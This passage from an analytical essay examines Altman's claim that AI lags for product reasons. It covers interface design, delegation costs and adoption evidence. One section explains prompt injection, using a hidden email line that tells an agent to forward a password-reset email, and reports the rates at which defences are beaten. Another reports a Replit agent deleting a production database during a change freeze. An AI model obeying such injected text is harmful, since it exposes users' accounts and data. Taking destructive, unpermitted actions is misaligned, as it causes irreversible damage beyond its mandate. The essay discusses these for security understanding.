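Speech is closer to ready than vision. OpenAI's GPT-4o, introduced in May 2024, answered spoken questions in about a third of a second on average, near the pace of human conversation. An assistant that speaks fluently can still fail at an errand, for example by confirming the wrong restaurant. But a company that wanted to build a talking assistant in 2026 could use speech technology that already exists.

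Vision is less dependable. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Several companies' models give the wrong answer when asked for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, which a person can answer by looking.

How much this matters depends on the product. An agent that uses email and booking systems can mostly work with text, where models are stronger, so the dinner could go ahead without good vision. An agent that operates ordinary software by looking at the screen has to find the right button every time. An assistant meant to watch its owner's surroundings through a camera needs good vision, because it has to cope with poor light and clutter.

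### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Connecting an agent to a mailbox or a calendar is no longer difficult. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents launched in September 2026, act through whatever accounts a user connects. Connecting an agent safely is harder, mainly because of *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions in content that an agent will read.

The attack works because a language model receives its owner's request and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from information. Suppose an agent sorting email opens a stranger's message containing a line, perhaps in white letters on a white background, that tells any AI assistant to forward the latest password-reset email to a certain address. The model may treat this instruction as part of its task, even though a person would either not see it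 or dismiss it.

The attack is dangerous when an AI assistant can see private data, read text from strangers and send information out, as an ordinary email assistant can. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, calls this combination of abilities a "lethal trifecta".

Developers train models to ignore such instructions, run separate programs that scan for them, and require the user to confirm risky actions. In August 2025, Anthropic tested its own browser agent on 123 cases, and attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the company's defences and 11.2% with them. By November, with a newer model and better defences, the rate was down to around 1% against an attacker that adapted its attempts, which Anthropic said was still a meaningful risk.

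For *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper from October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked twelve published defences. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates close to zero. The new attacks succeeded more often because they were designed for each defence. A low success rate for a fixed set of old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop a new one.

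The step arithmetic underestimates how often an agent under attack will fail, because it assumes that errors occur at random. An attacker looks for wording that works and can then send it to a million mailboxes. Even at a 1% success rate, a hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Checking helps only if the attack cannot also fool the checker, and the same trick may work on a second model that reads the same message.

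Limiting what the agent can do is the more dependable defence. If it can draft email but not send it, a hidden instruction can at worst produce a strange draft, which the owner may notice. But the owner then has to approve each message, so they can't fully hand over the errand. Nothing Altman said about early smartphones corresponds to the problem of hidden instructions. A Treo's poor browser was a nuisance, but the web pages it loaded did not contain instructions to make the phone forward its owner's email.

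### Context

Altman's own remarks provide evidence against his third premise. Just after he made the iPhone comparison, Senra asked him what was holding AI back now. Altman said he felt more limited by "the amount of useful context AI has on me", as quoted by The AI Corner. Context here means the information about a person and their situation that an AI system can use when it answers or acts.

A Chinese transcript, 凤凰网's *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录* (2026), includes his examples. Altman cannot read every post on OpenAI's internal Slack or every customer's account of where ChatGPT helped and where it failed. He could read more research papers, but they take a lot of mental effort. He would like an agent that reads all of this and advises him when he has a decision to make. He thought the industry had been right to concentrate on intelligence but had not thought enough, at the product level, about giving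 a model more context than any person could hold.

Altman thus treats missing context as a product problem, and his own examples support this view. He runs OpenAI, so he doesn't lack permission to use its Slack. Many research papers are public, and the customers' stories are presumably on OpenAI's systems already, though privacy rules may limit their use. All of this is text, which models process well. If he still lacks an assistant that reads his company's messages, it is most likely because nobody has built a good one.

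Part of the difficulty is still technical. Altman said that AI can read tens of thousands of pages of context and use them accurately within seconds. In 2025, several companies were selling models that could take in a million tokens at once, or about 1,500 pages, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 500 words per page. Beyond that, software has to search for the passages that seem relevant or summarise the material beforehand. Either method can leave out an important message, and the answer will read just as confidently without it. Choosing what matters for a decision also takes judgment, where METR found models weaker.

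Most people face a different obstacle, a lack of permission. The facts needed for the dinner are scattered across a phone, a work calendar and several messaging apps, and the companies that run those services decide what an outside assistant may see. The friends might also object to an AI system reading their messages. Better models do not provide this permission, but a good product can help to win it, as the iPhone did when Cingular changed its own systems to suit Apple.

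Some context is never recorded as data. A human assistant, for example, might learn from someone's tone of voice that two guests have fallen out. An AI system could learn this only by listening in on daily life or by being told, so the missing piece may be a new device as much as permission.

More context also makes prompt injection more dangerous. Strangers write the customer stories that Altman wants an agent to read, and any of them could hide an instruction in one. A successful attack on an agent that only gives advice might distort a recommendation, but if the agent also has access to everything on OpenAI's Slack and can send email, the attack might expose the company's secrets. The assistant Altman describes is the safer kind because he asked only for advice.

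Altman's third premise is close to true for an assistant that reads widely, drafts replies and makes suggestions. A good company could build one with the models of late 2026, provided that its owner can give it access to the material and makes the final decisions. The premise is false for an assistant that uses a mailbox and a payment card unsupervised, because such assistants are not yet reliable enough over many steps or resistant enough to hidden instructions. Altman, who has complained about his inbox, could have an agent draft his replies today, but he could not stop thinking about email altogether until agents improve in both respects.

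## What a new interface for AI would have to do

Altman will hand his inbox to an assistant only if telling it what he wants and checking its work take less effort than doing the job himself. A better interface can make both easier even if the model stays the same.

### Pointing and delegating

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) divides the effort of using a machine into two gaps. The *gulf of execution* lies between what a person wants and the commands the machine accepts. The *gulf of evaluation* lies between what the machine displays and what the person needs to know, such as whether the job is done. Norman later made both ideas standard among designers. A Treo owner looking for a restaurant faced the gulf of execution when entering the key combinations and the web address, and the gulf of evaluation when searching a long column of text for a phone number.

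*Direct manipulation* narrows both gaps. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, coined the term for operating a computer by acting on visible objects, in small, reversible steps with immediate feedback. Dragging a file into a folder is one example. Multi-touch goes further because when someone spreads two fingers on a photograph, it grows under their fingers almost instantly.

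*Delegation* means stating a goal and leaving the steps to software. Its best-known advocate in the 1990s was Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory, who debated Shneiderman at two conferences in 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) prints excerpts from the debates. Maes argued that people had more and more to keep track of on their computers, and that anyone with too much work eventually has to delegate. Her group had built agents that sold second-hand goods. An owner could tell one to ask $12 for a U2 album, accept no less than $9, and keep the price high until close to a two-month deadline. She also pointed out that people don't want to do some jobs, however good the tools are. For example, she would not repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface for fixing the engine.

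Shneiderman mainly worried that people would lose sight of what their software was doing and stop taking responsibility for it. He also thought they would miss unexpected patterns. His group had plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders on one screen to show how long each had waited for a treatment plan. Some odd lines on the plot turned out to come from drug busts, after which everyone arrested together had received a plan on the same day. He doubted that a programmer could have built an agent to anticipate such a pattern. Altman runs a similar risk if an agent reads his inbox for him, because he might miss a complaint that he would have noticed himself but never have asked the agent to watch for.

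By the end, Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less. Shneiderman could accept agents that worked beneath a screen the user controlled. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and said that "users must never feel out of control". She had also restricted her own work to jobs where a mistake, such as recommending the wrong web page, does little harm, and an agent with a payment card is well outside that limit.

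The iPhone succeeded with direct manipulation, whereas the almost invisible interface that Altman imagined in 2025 would rely on delegation. This difference weakens his comparison, because the success of one style of interface is poor evidence that a product can make the other succeed.

### Knowing what to ask for

Language models narrow the gulf of execution, since people can make requests in ordinary words. But *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) argues that people must first imagine what the model might do for them, how to ask for it and what a good result would look like, which they mostly didn't have to do with older software. A calculator's buttons show everything it can do, whereas an empty text box shows almost nothing. The paper calls the distance between a first intention and an effective prompt the *gulf of envisioning*.

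Its example is a request to "Write a toast for Taylor". The model will probably produce a bland toast, because the request doesn't mention that Taylor is the speaker's best friend, is retiring and plays golf, or that the speech should be funny and last five minutes. The speaker knows all this and may not realise that it needs saying. Subramonyam and colleagues derived their account from cognitive theory, and later studies have observed the same difficulties in practice.

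*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) describes a study in which 31 people who had never used an agent tried OpenAI's Operator and a rival, Manus. Each person attempted two of three tasks: planning a holiday, making slides, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development. Most got a reasonable result and liked the agents. But many thought everything depended on the first prompt, and they hesitated over it for fear of setting off a lot of unwanted work. Some typed only the first step of a task, and the agent treated it as the whole job. Others expected too little, including one who thought the agent would need source material for the slides and was delighted when it did the research itself.

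Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent. Operator often froze without an error message, and some people did not notice. Newer agents may freeze less often, but people probably still have trouble putting their preferences into words. Several participants wanted to choose their own flights because they could not easily explain how they weighed stops, departure times and frequent-flyer miles against one another.

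Vague instructions also reduce the quality of the work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which introduces OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, describes an experiment that cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the attached files. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

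### Seeing what an agent has done

AI may widen the gulf of evaluation. Someone who drags a file can see where it went, but someone who delegates a long task to an AI agent usually sees only the finished work, after the agent has made dozens of choices. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built for Microsoft Excel that stops whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each stop, the user can see the formula and the cells it affects, ask why the agent chose it, and correct just that step.

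Sixteen people compared the step-by-step agent with an equally capable one that lacked its features. With the step-by-step agent, they caught errors they would have missed in a final review and felt the result was partly their own. The study is small. In an earlier trial with eight people, stopping for too many small steps disrupted their work, and steps that combined too much were hard to check.

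*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when people cannot see or stop an agent in time. The researchers sorted 695 reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. In one incident, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes, and he found out afterwards. All 12 kinds occurred whether people were involved at every step or the agent took the lead, but when agents had more autonomy, the harm more often reached outsiders or could not be undone.

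Wang and colleagues conclude that what a person can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how a company sets up the agent, so the same model can fail differently in two products. They collected publicly reported cases, which cannot show how often agents fail. But the cases support Altman's description of a "product failure", since some of the missing controls, such as a way to step in before an agent deletes something, don't require a smarter model.

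### The cost of one email job

A simple calculation shows how much an interface can contribute. Suppose that an email job takes ten minutes by hand. An agent needs two minutes of instruction and three of checking. One time in five it fails, and the owner spends ten minutes repairing the damage. The expected cost in the owner's time is

2 + 3 + (0.2 × 10) = 7 minutes.

The agent saves its owner three minutes on average, but it would save none if it failed half the time. These figures exclude the agent's working time, because the owner can do something else while waiting.

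| Change | Instruction | Checking | Failure rate | Repair | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 min | 3 min | 20% | 10 min | 7 min |
| Model fails half as often | 2 min | 3 min | 10% | 10 min | 6 min |
| Model never fails, but the owner still checks | 2 min | 3 min | 0% | none | 5 min |
| Interface halves instruction and checking | 1 min | 1.5 min | 20% | 10 min | 4.5 min |
| Interface also makes repairs quicker | 1 min | 1.5 min | 20% | 4 min | 3.3 min |
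| Both improved interface and halved failure rate | 1 min | 1.5 min | 10% | 4 min | 2.9 min |

A better interface mainly reduces the time people spend instructing an agent, checking its work and repairing failures, while a better model mainly reduces the failure rate. In this example, halving the time for instruction and checking saves more time than a flawless model would. That result depends on how long repairs take. If each repair took an hour, the job would take an average of 17 minutes with the original agent, 14.5 with the better interface and still 5 with the flawless model.

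The division of labour is not strict, because a model that infers more of what its owner wants needs less instruction. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues that closing the gulf of envisioning will require both easier ways to guide models and models that understand people better.

Patwardhan and colleagues did a similar calculation for professional tasks that took experts 404 minutes on average. GPT-5 finished them about 90 times faster. But reviewing its work took 109 minutes, and graders judged it better than the expert's only 39% of the time. If the expert reviewed one attempt and redid the task by hand whenever it fell short, the whole process was only 1.12 times faster than the expert working alone. With repeated attempts, it was 1.39 times faster.

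Current models would do better than GPT-5, but the time spent on review limits the gain. Using the same figures, Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that even a model that never failed would make the work only 3.6 times faster if the expert still reviewed everything. The true limit could be higher, because the review times come from graders comparing finished work, who may read more closely than a busy owner would. It could also be lower, because the calculation leaves out the time needed to write the instructions.

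An owner can't easily tell when the model is good enough to use without checking. By the rule Lijo uses, an owner has to check about 300 emails in a row and find no failures to be 95% confident that the agent fails on fewer than one in 100.

The calculation also assumes that checking catches every failure. Suppose it catches only half, and each missed failure takes an hour of apologies and corrections later. The email job then takes 12 minutes on average, longer than doing it by hand. Lijo tested the effect of misplaced trust on an AI reviewer, which checked drafts containing nine figures each. When he told it that the drafter made errors ten times less often than it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per draft, and the share of drafts that went through with a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5%. The reviewer was a model, so the experiment doesn't measure how people behave.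 But an interface that makes work look more trustworthy than it is could plausibly lead people to spend less time checking and miss more mistakes.

### Five candidates

Companies are trying at least five kinds of interface for AI, which differ in how a person states a goal and sees the result.

| Interface | Stating the goal | Seeing the result |
|---|---|---|
| Text chat | Typing it | Reading a reply |
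| Live voice | Saying it, perhaps while pointing | Listening, or looking at a screen |
| Agent that operates existing software | Typing or saying it | Watching the agent work, or opening the finished product |
| Generated interface | Typing it, then using controls that the model creates | Exploring a page for that one request |
| Assistant that acts unasked | Setting preferences in advance, or saying nothing | Receiving a suggestion or finished work |

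Text chat accepts almost any request and lets people refine it over several turns. The best evidence for it is its popularity. In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), Altman recalled that developers built few lasting businesses on GPT-3, but people loved talking to the model on a test page even though it was terrible at conversation. This was part of the reason OpenAI built ChatGPT. He still thinks chat can go much further. In an interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, he noted that someone can already type a request to cure cancer, but the model can't fulfill it.

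Chat is weaker at showing people what they could ask for and at presenting the answer. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) argues that a single text box encourages people to send one request and expect a finished answer, even when they have not worked out what they want. Chat is also awkward for small corrections. Participants in the study by Shome and colleagues wanted to fix slides themselves instead of describing each change.

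**Live voice** is useful when a person's hands or eyes are busy, and it can also be combined with a mouse or touch. Maes described a system by her colleague Henry Lieberman in which a person demonstrated a procedure with the mouse and said aloud which corner of a rectangle mattered. Altman told Sequoia 28 years later that what interested him most about ChatGPT's voice mode was that people could talk and tap at once. He admitted that OpenAI had "not cracked" the combination and had yet to make a good enough voice product.

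Speech recognition has improved enormously since 1997, but Shneiderman also objected that speaking commands uses the same short-term memory people need for solving problems, whereas they can point and think at the same time. Better recognition does not fix that. Listening is also a slow way to check work. Someone can compare six restaurants on a screen at a glance but would struggle to remember all six from a spoken list. This is a problem for any device without a screen, including the speaker OpenAI is planning.

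**Agents that operate existing software** read the screen, click and type much as a person does. They can therefore use websites that haven't been adapted for them, and the user can take over at any point. Shome and colleagues asked participants to rate the agents on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100. Operator averaged 88.8 for holiday planning, which is high, though the tasks were easy and the agents were new to everyone.

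These agents have trouble because they use screens designed for people. Websites blocked them as suspected bots, and some participants thought they could have searched faster themselves. Handing over control was also confusing. One participant took Operator's request to sign in to a slide-making site as a refusal to do the work: "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me". Agents that act through connected accounts, such as OpenAI's Dots, can avoid some of these screens, but their owners then see less of the work.

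**Generated interfaces** present each answer as a small web page that the model writes for that request, with images, sliders or a game if they help. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's version on 92 prompts from users of a public chatbot site. Raters preferred the generated page to an ordinary formatted chat reply 82.8% of the time, and 90.5% of the time on a separate set of information-seeking prompts. The generated page won 35.3% of comparisons with pages that the researchers had paid web developers to make, and lost 50.0%, with the rest neutral.

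These are the strongest figures for any of the five, but they measure what people liked at first sight. Raters did not have to finish a task or find a mistake in the answer, the kind of test Shneiderman demanded of interface designers in 1997. They also saw pages prepared in advance, so they never waited the minute or two a page often takes to generate. If every answer has a new layout, people have to find their way around each one.

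The study also complicates Altman's distinction between pieces and products. Two of Google's older models produced errors in 29% and 60% of the pages for the chatbot prompts, while its newer models produced none. A designer could have had this product idea earlier and still been unable to build it well, just as Apple at first couldn't build a good on-screen keyboard.

**Assistants that act unasked** could spare users the work of giving instructions. Altman told a16z that he imagined devices that are always aware of what is happening around their owner and decide what to show and when. Maes's group built a modest version in the 1990s, the Remembrance Agent. While someone read an email, it brought up earlier messages from the same sender, including any the reader had forgotten to answer. Such demonstrations show that the idea can work, but they are much weaker evidence than a comparison tested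 with users.

An assistant that acts on its own usually has to be right more often than one that only makes suggestions, because its mistakes take longer to fix. If a good suggestion saves three minutes and a bad one takes 15 seconds to dismiss, suggestions are worth having when more than one in 13 is good. If the assistant acts without asking, and each mistake takes ten minutes to repair, more than three in four of its actions have to be good. People also differ in how much initiative they want an assistant to take. Some of Shome and colleagues' participants were happy to let the agent plan a whole slide deck, while others wanted a say in every slide.

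### Whether AI can have one equivalent of multi-touch

Multi-touch gestures worked almost everywhere on the iPhone, so people who had learned to pinch a photograph also knew how to enlarge a map or a web page. Stating a goal in plain words could become just as general a way to use AI. If people took every job to the same place, they would no longer have to choose between using the computer themselves and asking Codex. People already use one chat box for recipes, legal questions and code, which suggests that this is possible.

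The case against a single display is that people need to see different things for different jobs. A writer checking an edited article wants the old and new wording side by side. A shopper wants prices, delivery dates and return policies laid out for comparison. A programmer wants a list of changed lines and the test results. One display would not serve all three well, and a spoken summary would not work for any of them.

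Shome and colleagues' usability scores are consistent with this, since neither design scored higher on both tasks. Operator scored 88.8 to Manus's 78.0 for holiday planning, but 69.8 to Manus's 90.6 for slides. The exact gaps mean little because each group had only 9 to 13 people, and Operator's trouble with slide-making websites explains part of its low score.

The two cases are compatible, because one is about how users make requests and the other is about how they check results. The iPhone used the same gestures across programs but gave each program its own screen. An AI product could likewise take every request in the same way and show the result in whatever form suits the job, perhaps on a generated page. A single way of checking results is not plausible, though, and checking takes much of the remaining time in both the email example and the GDPval figures.

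Delegation also cannot reproduce the immediate feedback that made the pinch feel natural. The picture grows as the fingers move, so a person sees any mistake at once and reverses it with the same two fingers. An agent may work for an hour before there is anything to see. The nearest substitute would be a small set of controls, the same for every job, that let people stop the agent at any time, review its last few steps and undo them. One participant in Shome and colleagues' study asked for such a control, saying, "I'd like a pause button if it's going off the rails". Unlike changes to a draft, payments and sent emails often can't be undone, so the product would have to hold such actions until the user had a chance to review them.

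## Whether products or habits hold people back

Altman's fourth premise is that people use AI less than its abilities allow, or use it in older ways. This supports his conclusion only if the reason is a missing product. Earlier in the interview, before mentioning product failure, he had blamed inertia.

### Two explanations in one interview

Senra had asked Altman about a forecast by Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, which makes software for online shops. According to TNW, Lütke had said on Senra's podcast that 2026 would be the year when every business was up for grabs. He expected somebody to build a version of Shopify designed around AI and wanted to do it himself, so he was rebuilding the product from scratch at night. Altman admires Lütke and, in 凤凰网's transcript, puts him six to eight months ahead of other chief executives. But he doubted the date and thought the forecast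 held for many software businesses, not for every business. In 2023, he had wrongly expected GPT-4 to upend the software industry quickly.

Altman blamed his mistake on the economy, which he said "just has so much inertia". Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time* quotes him as saying that people go on buying from the same company and "keep wanting to use their tools in the same way". He was grateful for this, because it would make the transition smoother. His example was Blockbuster, the video rental chain that people kept visiting after Netflix began posting DVDs to their homes. He concluded that changing behaviour is "much harder than the tech nerds realize".

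Neither example is clearly a case of inertia. Someone who wanted a film that evening could not wait for one to arrive by post, so Blockbuster was sometimes the better product. And GPT-4 was probably too weak to upend the software industry, since even two years later the best models' time horizon was only about an hour.

The word "inertia" also covers both personal habits, which can persist even when nobody else objects to a change, and an organisation's contracts, approval rules and division of work, which no single employee can alter. Habits, organisational constraints and poor products each lead to a different prediction about what a much better product would do.

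| Main obstacle | What should follow when a much better product arrives |
|---|---|
| Poor products | People who ignored earlier versions take it up within months, at home and at work |
| Personal habit | Uptake is slow even among people who are free to choose, and newcomers without an old routine switch first |
| Organisations | Individuals take it up quickly, but their employers get little more done until they rearrange the work |

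Testing these predictions requires a measure of product quality other than how fast the product spreads. If slow spread always meant that a product wasn't good enough, no evidence could count against the "product failure" explanation. Better signs of quality are whether people who try a product do better work with it and whether they still use it months later.

### Altman's inbox

Altman told Senra that he had used computers in the same way for 20 years. He knows he should not be pasting text between messaging apps or scrolling through his inbox for the least painful message to open, but he said something in his mind is "encoded" to treat this as "what it means to work". He would never say he likes working this way, but he apparently does "by revealed preference", an economists' term for judging what people want by what they do. In 凤凰网's transcript, he adds that his behaviour makes no sense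 unless he secretly enjoys it or gets some satisfaction from it.

Altman doesn't face several obstacles that other people do. He can afford Codex, knows what it can do and needs no employer's permission to use it. Habit, the product or both could still be holding him back, and it is unclear from his story which. When he says Codex would be faster, he may not be counting the time he would spend instructing it and checking its work. A wrong reply from the head of OpenAI could also do serious damage, and he may learn things from reading his own email that a summary would leave out. If so, he has good reasons to keep handling his email by hand, and his guilt about it is misplaced.

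Altman could test whether habit or the product was holding him back by letting Codex handle all his email for a month and then deciding whether to continue. If he kept using it, habit had probably been the obstacle, but if he stopped because checking its work took too long, the product was the problem. The result would apply only to him, and his inbox is unusual.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Immorlica, 2025) describes a similar experiment by Microsoft, a six-month trial with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half of them received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside the programs they already used for email, documents and meetings, so they did not have to straddle two worlds, as Altman put it. Both groups could also use ChatGPT and similar tools, so the trial measured the effect of adding Copilot to whatever AI people were already using.

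*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) reports that workers with Copilot answered as many email conversations as their colleagues, but somewhat faster. They used Copilot most often to summarise meetings, yet their time in meetings did not fall in the same way. The paper suggests that when meetings become more effective, people may move more work into them, such as brainstorming. Another likely reason is that a worker can answer email faster without anyone's agreement but cannot shorten a meeting alone. The email result gives some support to Altman's product explanation, while the meetings result fits the organisational one better. However, the trial ran in 2023 and 2024, before agents like Codex could take over whole jobs.

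### Heavy and typical users

ChatGPT grew quickly from 1 million users in 2022 to more than 800 million a week, according to OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang*. A general reluctance to try AI therefore cannot be what holds people back, so premise 4 has to be about how they use it.

OpenAI argues that most people use only a fraction of what ChatGPT can do. Its main evidence is that the typical power user, someone above the 95th percentile of usage, uses seven times as much "thinking" as the typical user. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, the typical user here is the median paying customer. OpenAI measured thinking by counting reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while working through a problem, on the assumption that harder questions need more of them.

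The gap is real, but it is weak evidence of wasted ability. The top 5% of users of almost anything use it far more than the median user. A physicist will need more reasoning than someone planning a week's meals, and the meal planner may already be getting everything they want. Token counts also measure how much work the model does, not the value of its answer. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* goes further, saying that power users can produce more economically valuable work as a result, which usage data alone cannot show. OpenAI also sells the computing power that heavier use requires.

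A similar gap exists inside companies. *OpenAI report reveals a 6x productivity gap between AI power users* (Nunez, 2025) covers OpenAI's data from more than 7 million workplace accounts. The heaviest users sent up to 17 times as many messages about coding and data analysis as the median employee, although both had the same access and so the same interface. Their jobs may explain part of the difference, since some workers are analysts and others are not. Despite the headline, a count of messages does not measure productivity.

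More use of AI does not always bring more benefit. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* summarises a 2026 study by Daniotti and colleagues, which estimates that AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, yet only the experienced programmers gained. Beginners had no old habits to overcome and had adopted the tool more fully. They probably lacked the skill to judge its output, which is a different obstacle from habits or the interface.

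The better evidence for premise 4 is what people ask ChatGPT to do. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of OpenAI's 2025 usage study, reports that the most common use at work was writing, and that most of these requests were to edit, critique, translate or otherwise rework existing text. Outside work, people mainly wanted practical guidance (28.8% of non-work uses) or information (24.4%). People used to give these jobs to a colleague, a search engine or a spellchecker. Altman's claim that people use AI in older ways is therefore fair for 2025, although many of the agents that could do more were then new or unreliable.

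### Writing software and releasing it

Programmers are the best test of what happens when the product is good, because they have had capable agents for longer than anyone else and many choose their own tools. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier, before the tool had spread.

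The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a programmer types, interactive agents write code while the programmer watches, and autonomous agents work on a task unsupervised and return finished changes. The table shows how much each generation added to a developer's weekly output, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Stage of the work | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
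|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases (versions offered to users) | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

The three generations together raised commits by about 180% and releases by about 30%. These totals are not quite comparable, because autonomous agents cannot publish releases, so they add only to the commits total. Without them, commits rose by about 145%, still almost five times the increase in releases.

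Developers chose when to adopt these tools, and people often adopt a tool when they are about to be busy. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who started a GitHub subscription without AI features. Their activity jumped at first and then returned to normal, whereas the gains from AI lasted.

The researchers explain the loss between code and releases with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor *A* and people do no more work than before, the next stage grows by a factor of

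(0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

The numbers come from fitting the model to the autocomplete results. They imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. The next stage grows by 43% if *A* is 2 and by only 59% if *A* is infinite. Applying the formula five times, from lines of code through files, commits, pull requests and projects to releases, gives 8% more releases if the amount of code doubles and 9% more if the supply of code is unlimited.

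Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, so these percentages are illustrations. But they show why a better interface for requesting code would not close the gap. It would mostly produce more code, which is already plentiful, and somebody would still have to review the changes, test the product and decide whether to release it. An interface that made review easier would help. Interactive agents have already raised releases by more than autocomplete did because they also assist with later stages. The researchers expect the gap may narrow as AI takes on more of those stages. People would still have to agree with their colleagues on what to release.

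Finding users is harder still. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat between 2024 and 2025, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The data cannot show whether the extra apps are bad or people are slow to discover good ones, a question similar to Altman's about products and habits.

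One result in the study fits neither of his explanations. The researchers followed people who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its release. The effect on their commits stabilized while the tool ran on two earlier models, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a third, Opus 4.5. These people had already changed their habits and were using much the same interface. Demirer and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the better model, so for programmers in 2025, at least, one piece of the technology was still improving enough to affect their work.

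### The factory and the electric motor

Some researchers think Altman was right about inertia and that better products will not overcome it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace at which people and organisations change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast AI transforms society.

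Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. A perfect interface would help chemists get candidate drugs to trials sooner, but it wouldn't make the trials any shorter. To reduce the delay, Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and how regulators could work differently. Institutions would have to answer those questions, rather than product designers.

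Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has extended the argument to office work. Once people understand a job well enough to specify it as a task, they can hand it to AI. They are left with the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to define, so people would remain a bottleneck even if AI did every task. He points out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster.

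The best historical case for this view comes from the economic historian Paul David's 1990 paper on the electrification of American factories, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Narayanan and Kapoor retell it in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but large productivity gains in manufacturing did not arrive until the 1920s. Many factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. They kept the overhead shafts and belts that carried power to every machine, so the machines had to stay where the shafts could reach them.

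The gains came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey factories and stop one machine without stopping the rest. An easier switch on the original motor would not have made these changes possible. A company that gives its programmers agents but keeps its old approval process is in a similar position to the factory that kept its shafts.

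Forty years is not a sensible forecast for AI, though. Factory owners had money tied up in buildings and steam engines that still worked, and David thought it was often reasonable to wait until these wore out. A software company can change its approval process in a week if its managers agree. The history still suggests that new firms should gain first, because they have nothing to rearrange. Lütke's nightly rebuilding of Shopify fits this view, as does Altman's prediction, reported by TNW, of an unprecedented boom in small businesses. If established companies were slow only because AI products are poor, startups using the same products would not have this advantage.

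### At home and at work

A defender of Altman could reply that the iPhone changed people's habits without needing their employers' approval. People bought it even though it lacked corporate email, and they could use its maps without their offices having to reorganise.

For personal use, the reply is convincing, because ChatGPT's growth shows that habits don't always make good products spread slowly. ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of people faster than the iPhone did, partly because it was free and ran on devices they already owned. It has also spread beyond early adopters. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports growth across age groups and deeper use in more countries.

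Neither the iPhone nor ChatGPT required people to give up much. iPhone owners could still make calls and play music, and ChatGPT users can still search the web. Handing an inbox to a personal agent means giving up a routine that feels like work and trusting software with the result. ChatGPT's rapid spread is therefore only modest evidence that a personal agent would spread as fast.

The reply is right about how AI enters the workplace. Over a quarter of American workers say they use ChatGPT for their jobs, as do 45% of those with postgraduate degrees, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* (2026). OpenAI says workers brought it from their personal lives, without the long rollouts usual for business software. Even so, work use has grown more slowly than other use. In the 2025 usage study, work messages more than tripled while non-work messages grew about eightfold.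 The comparison probably understates work use, because the study covered consumer accounts and some employees had moved to company-paid accounts.

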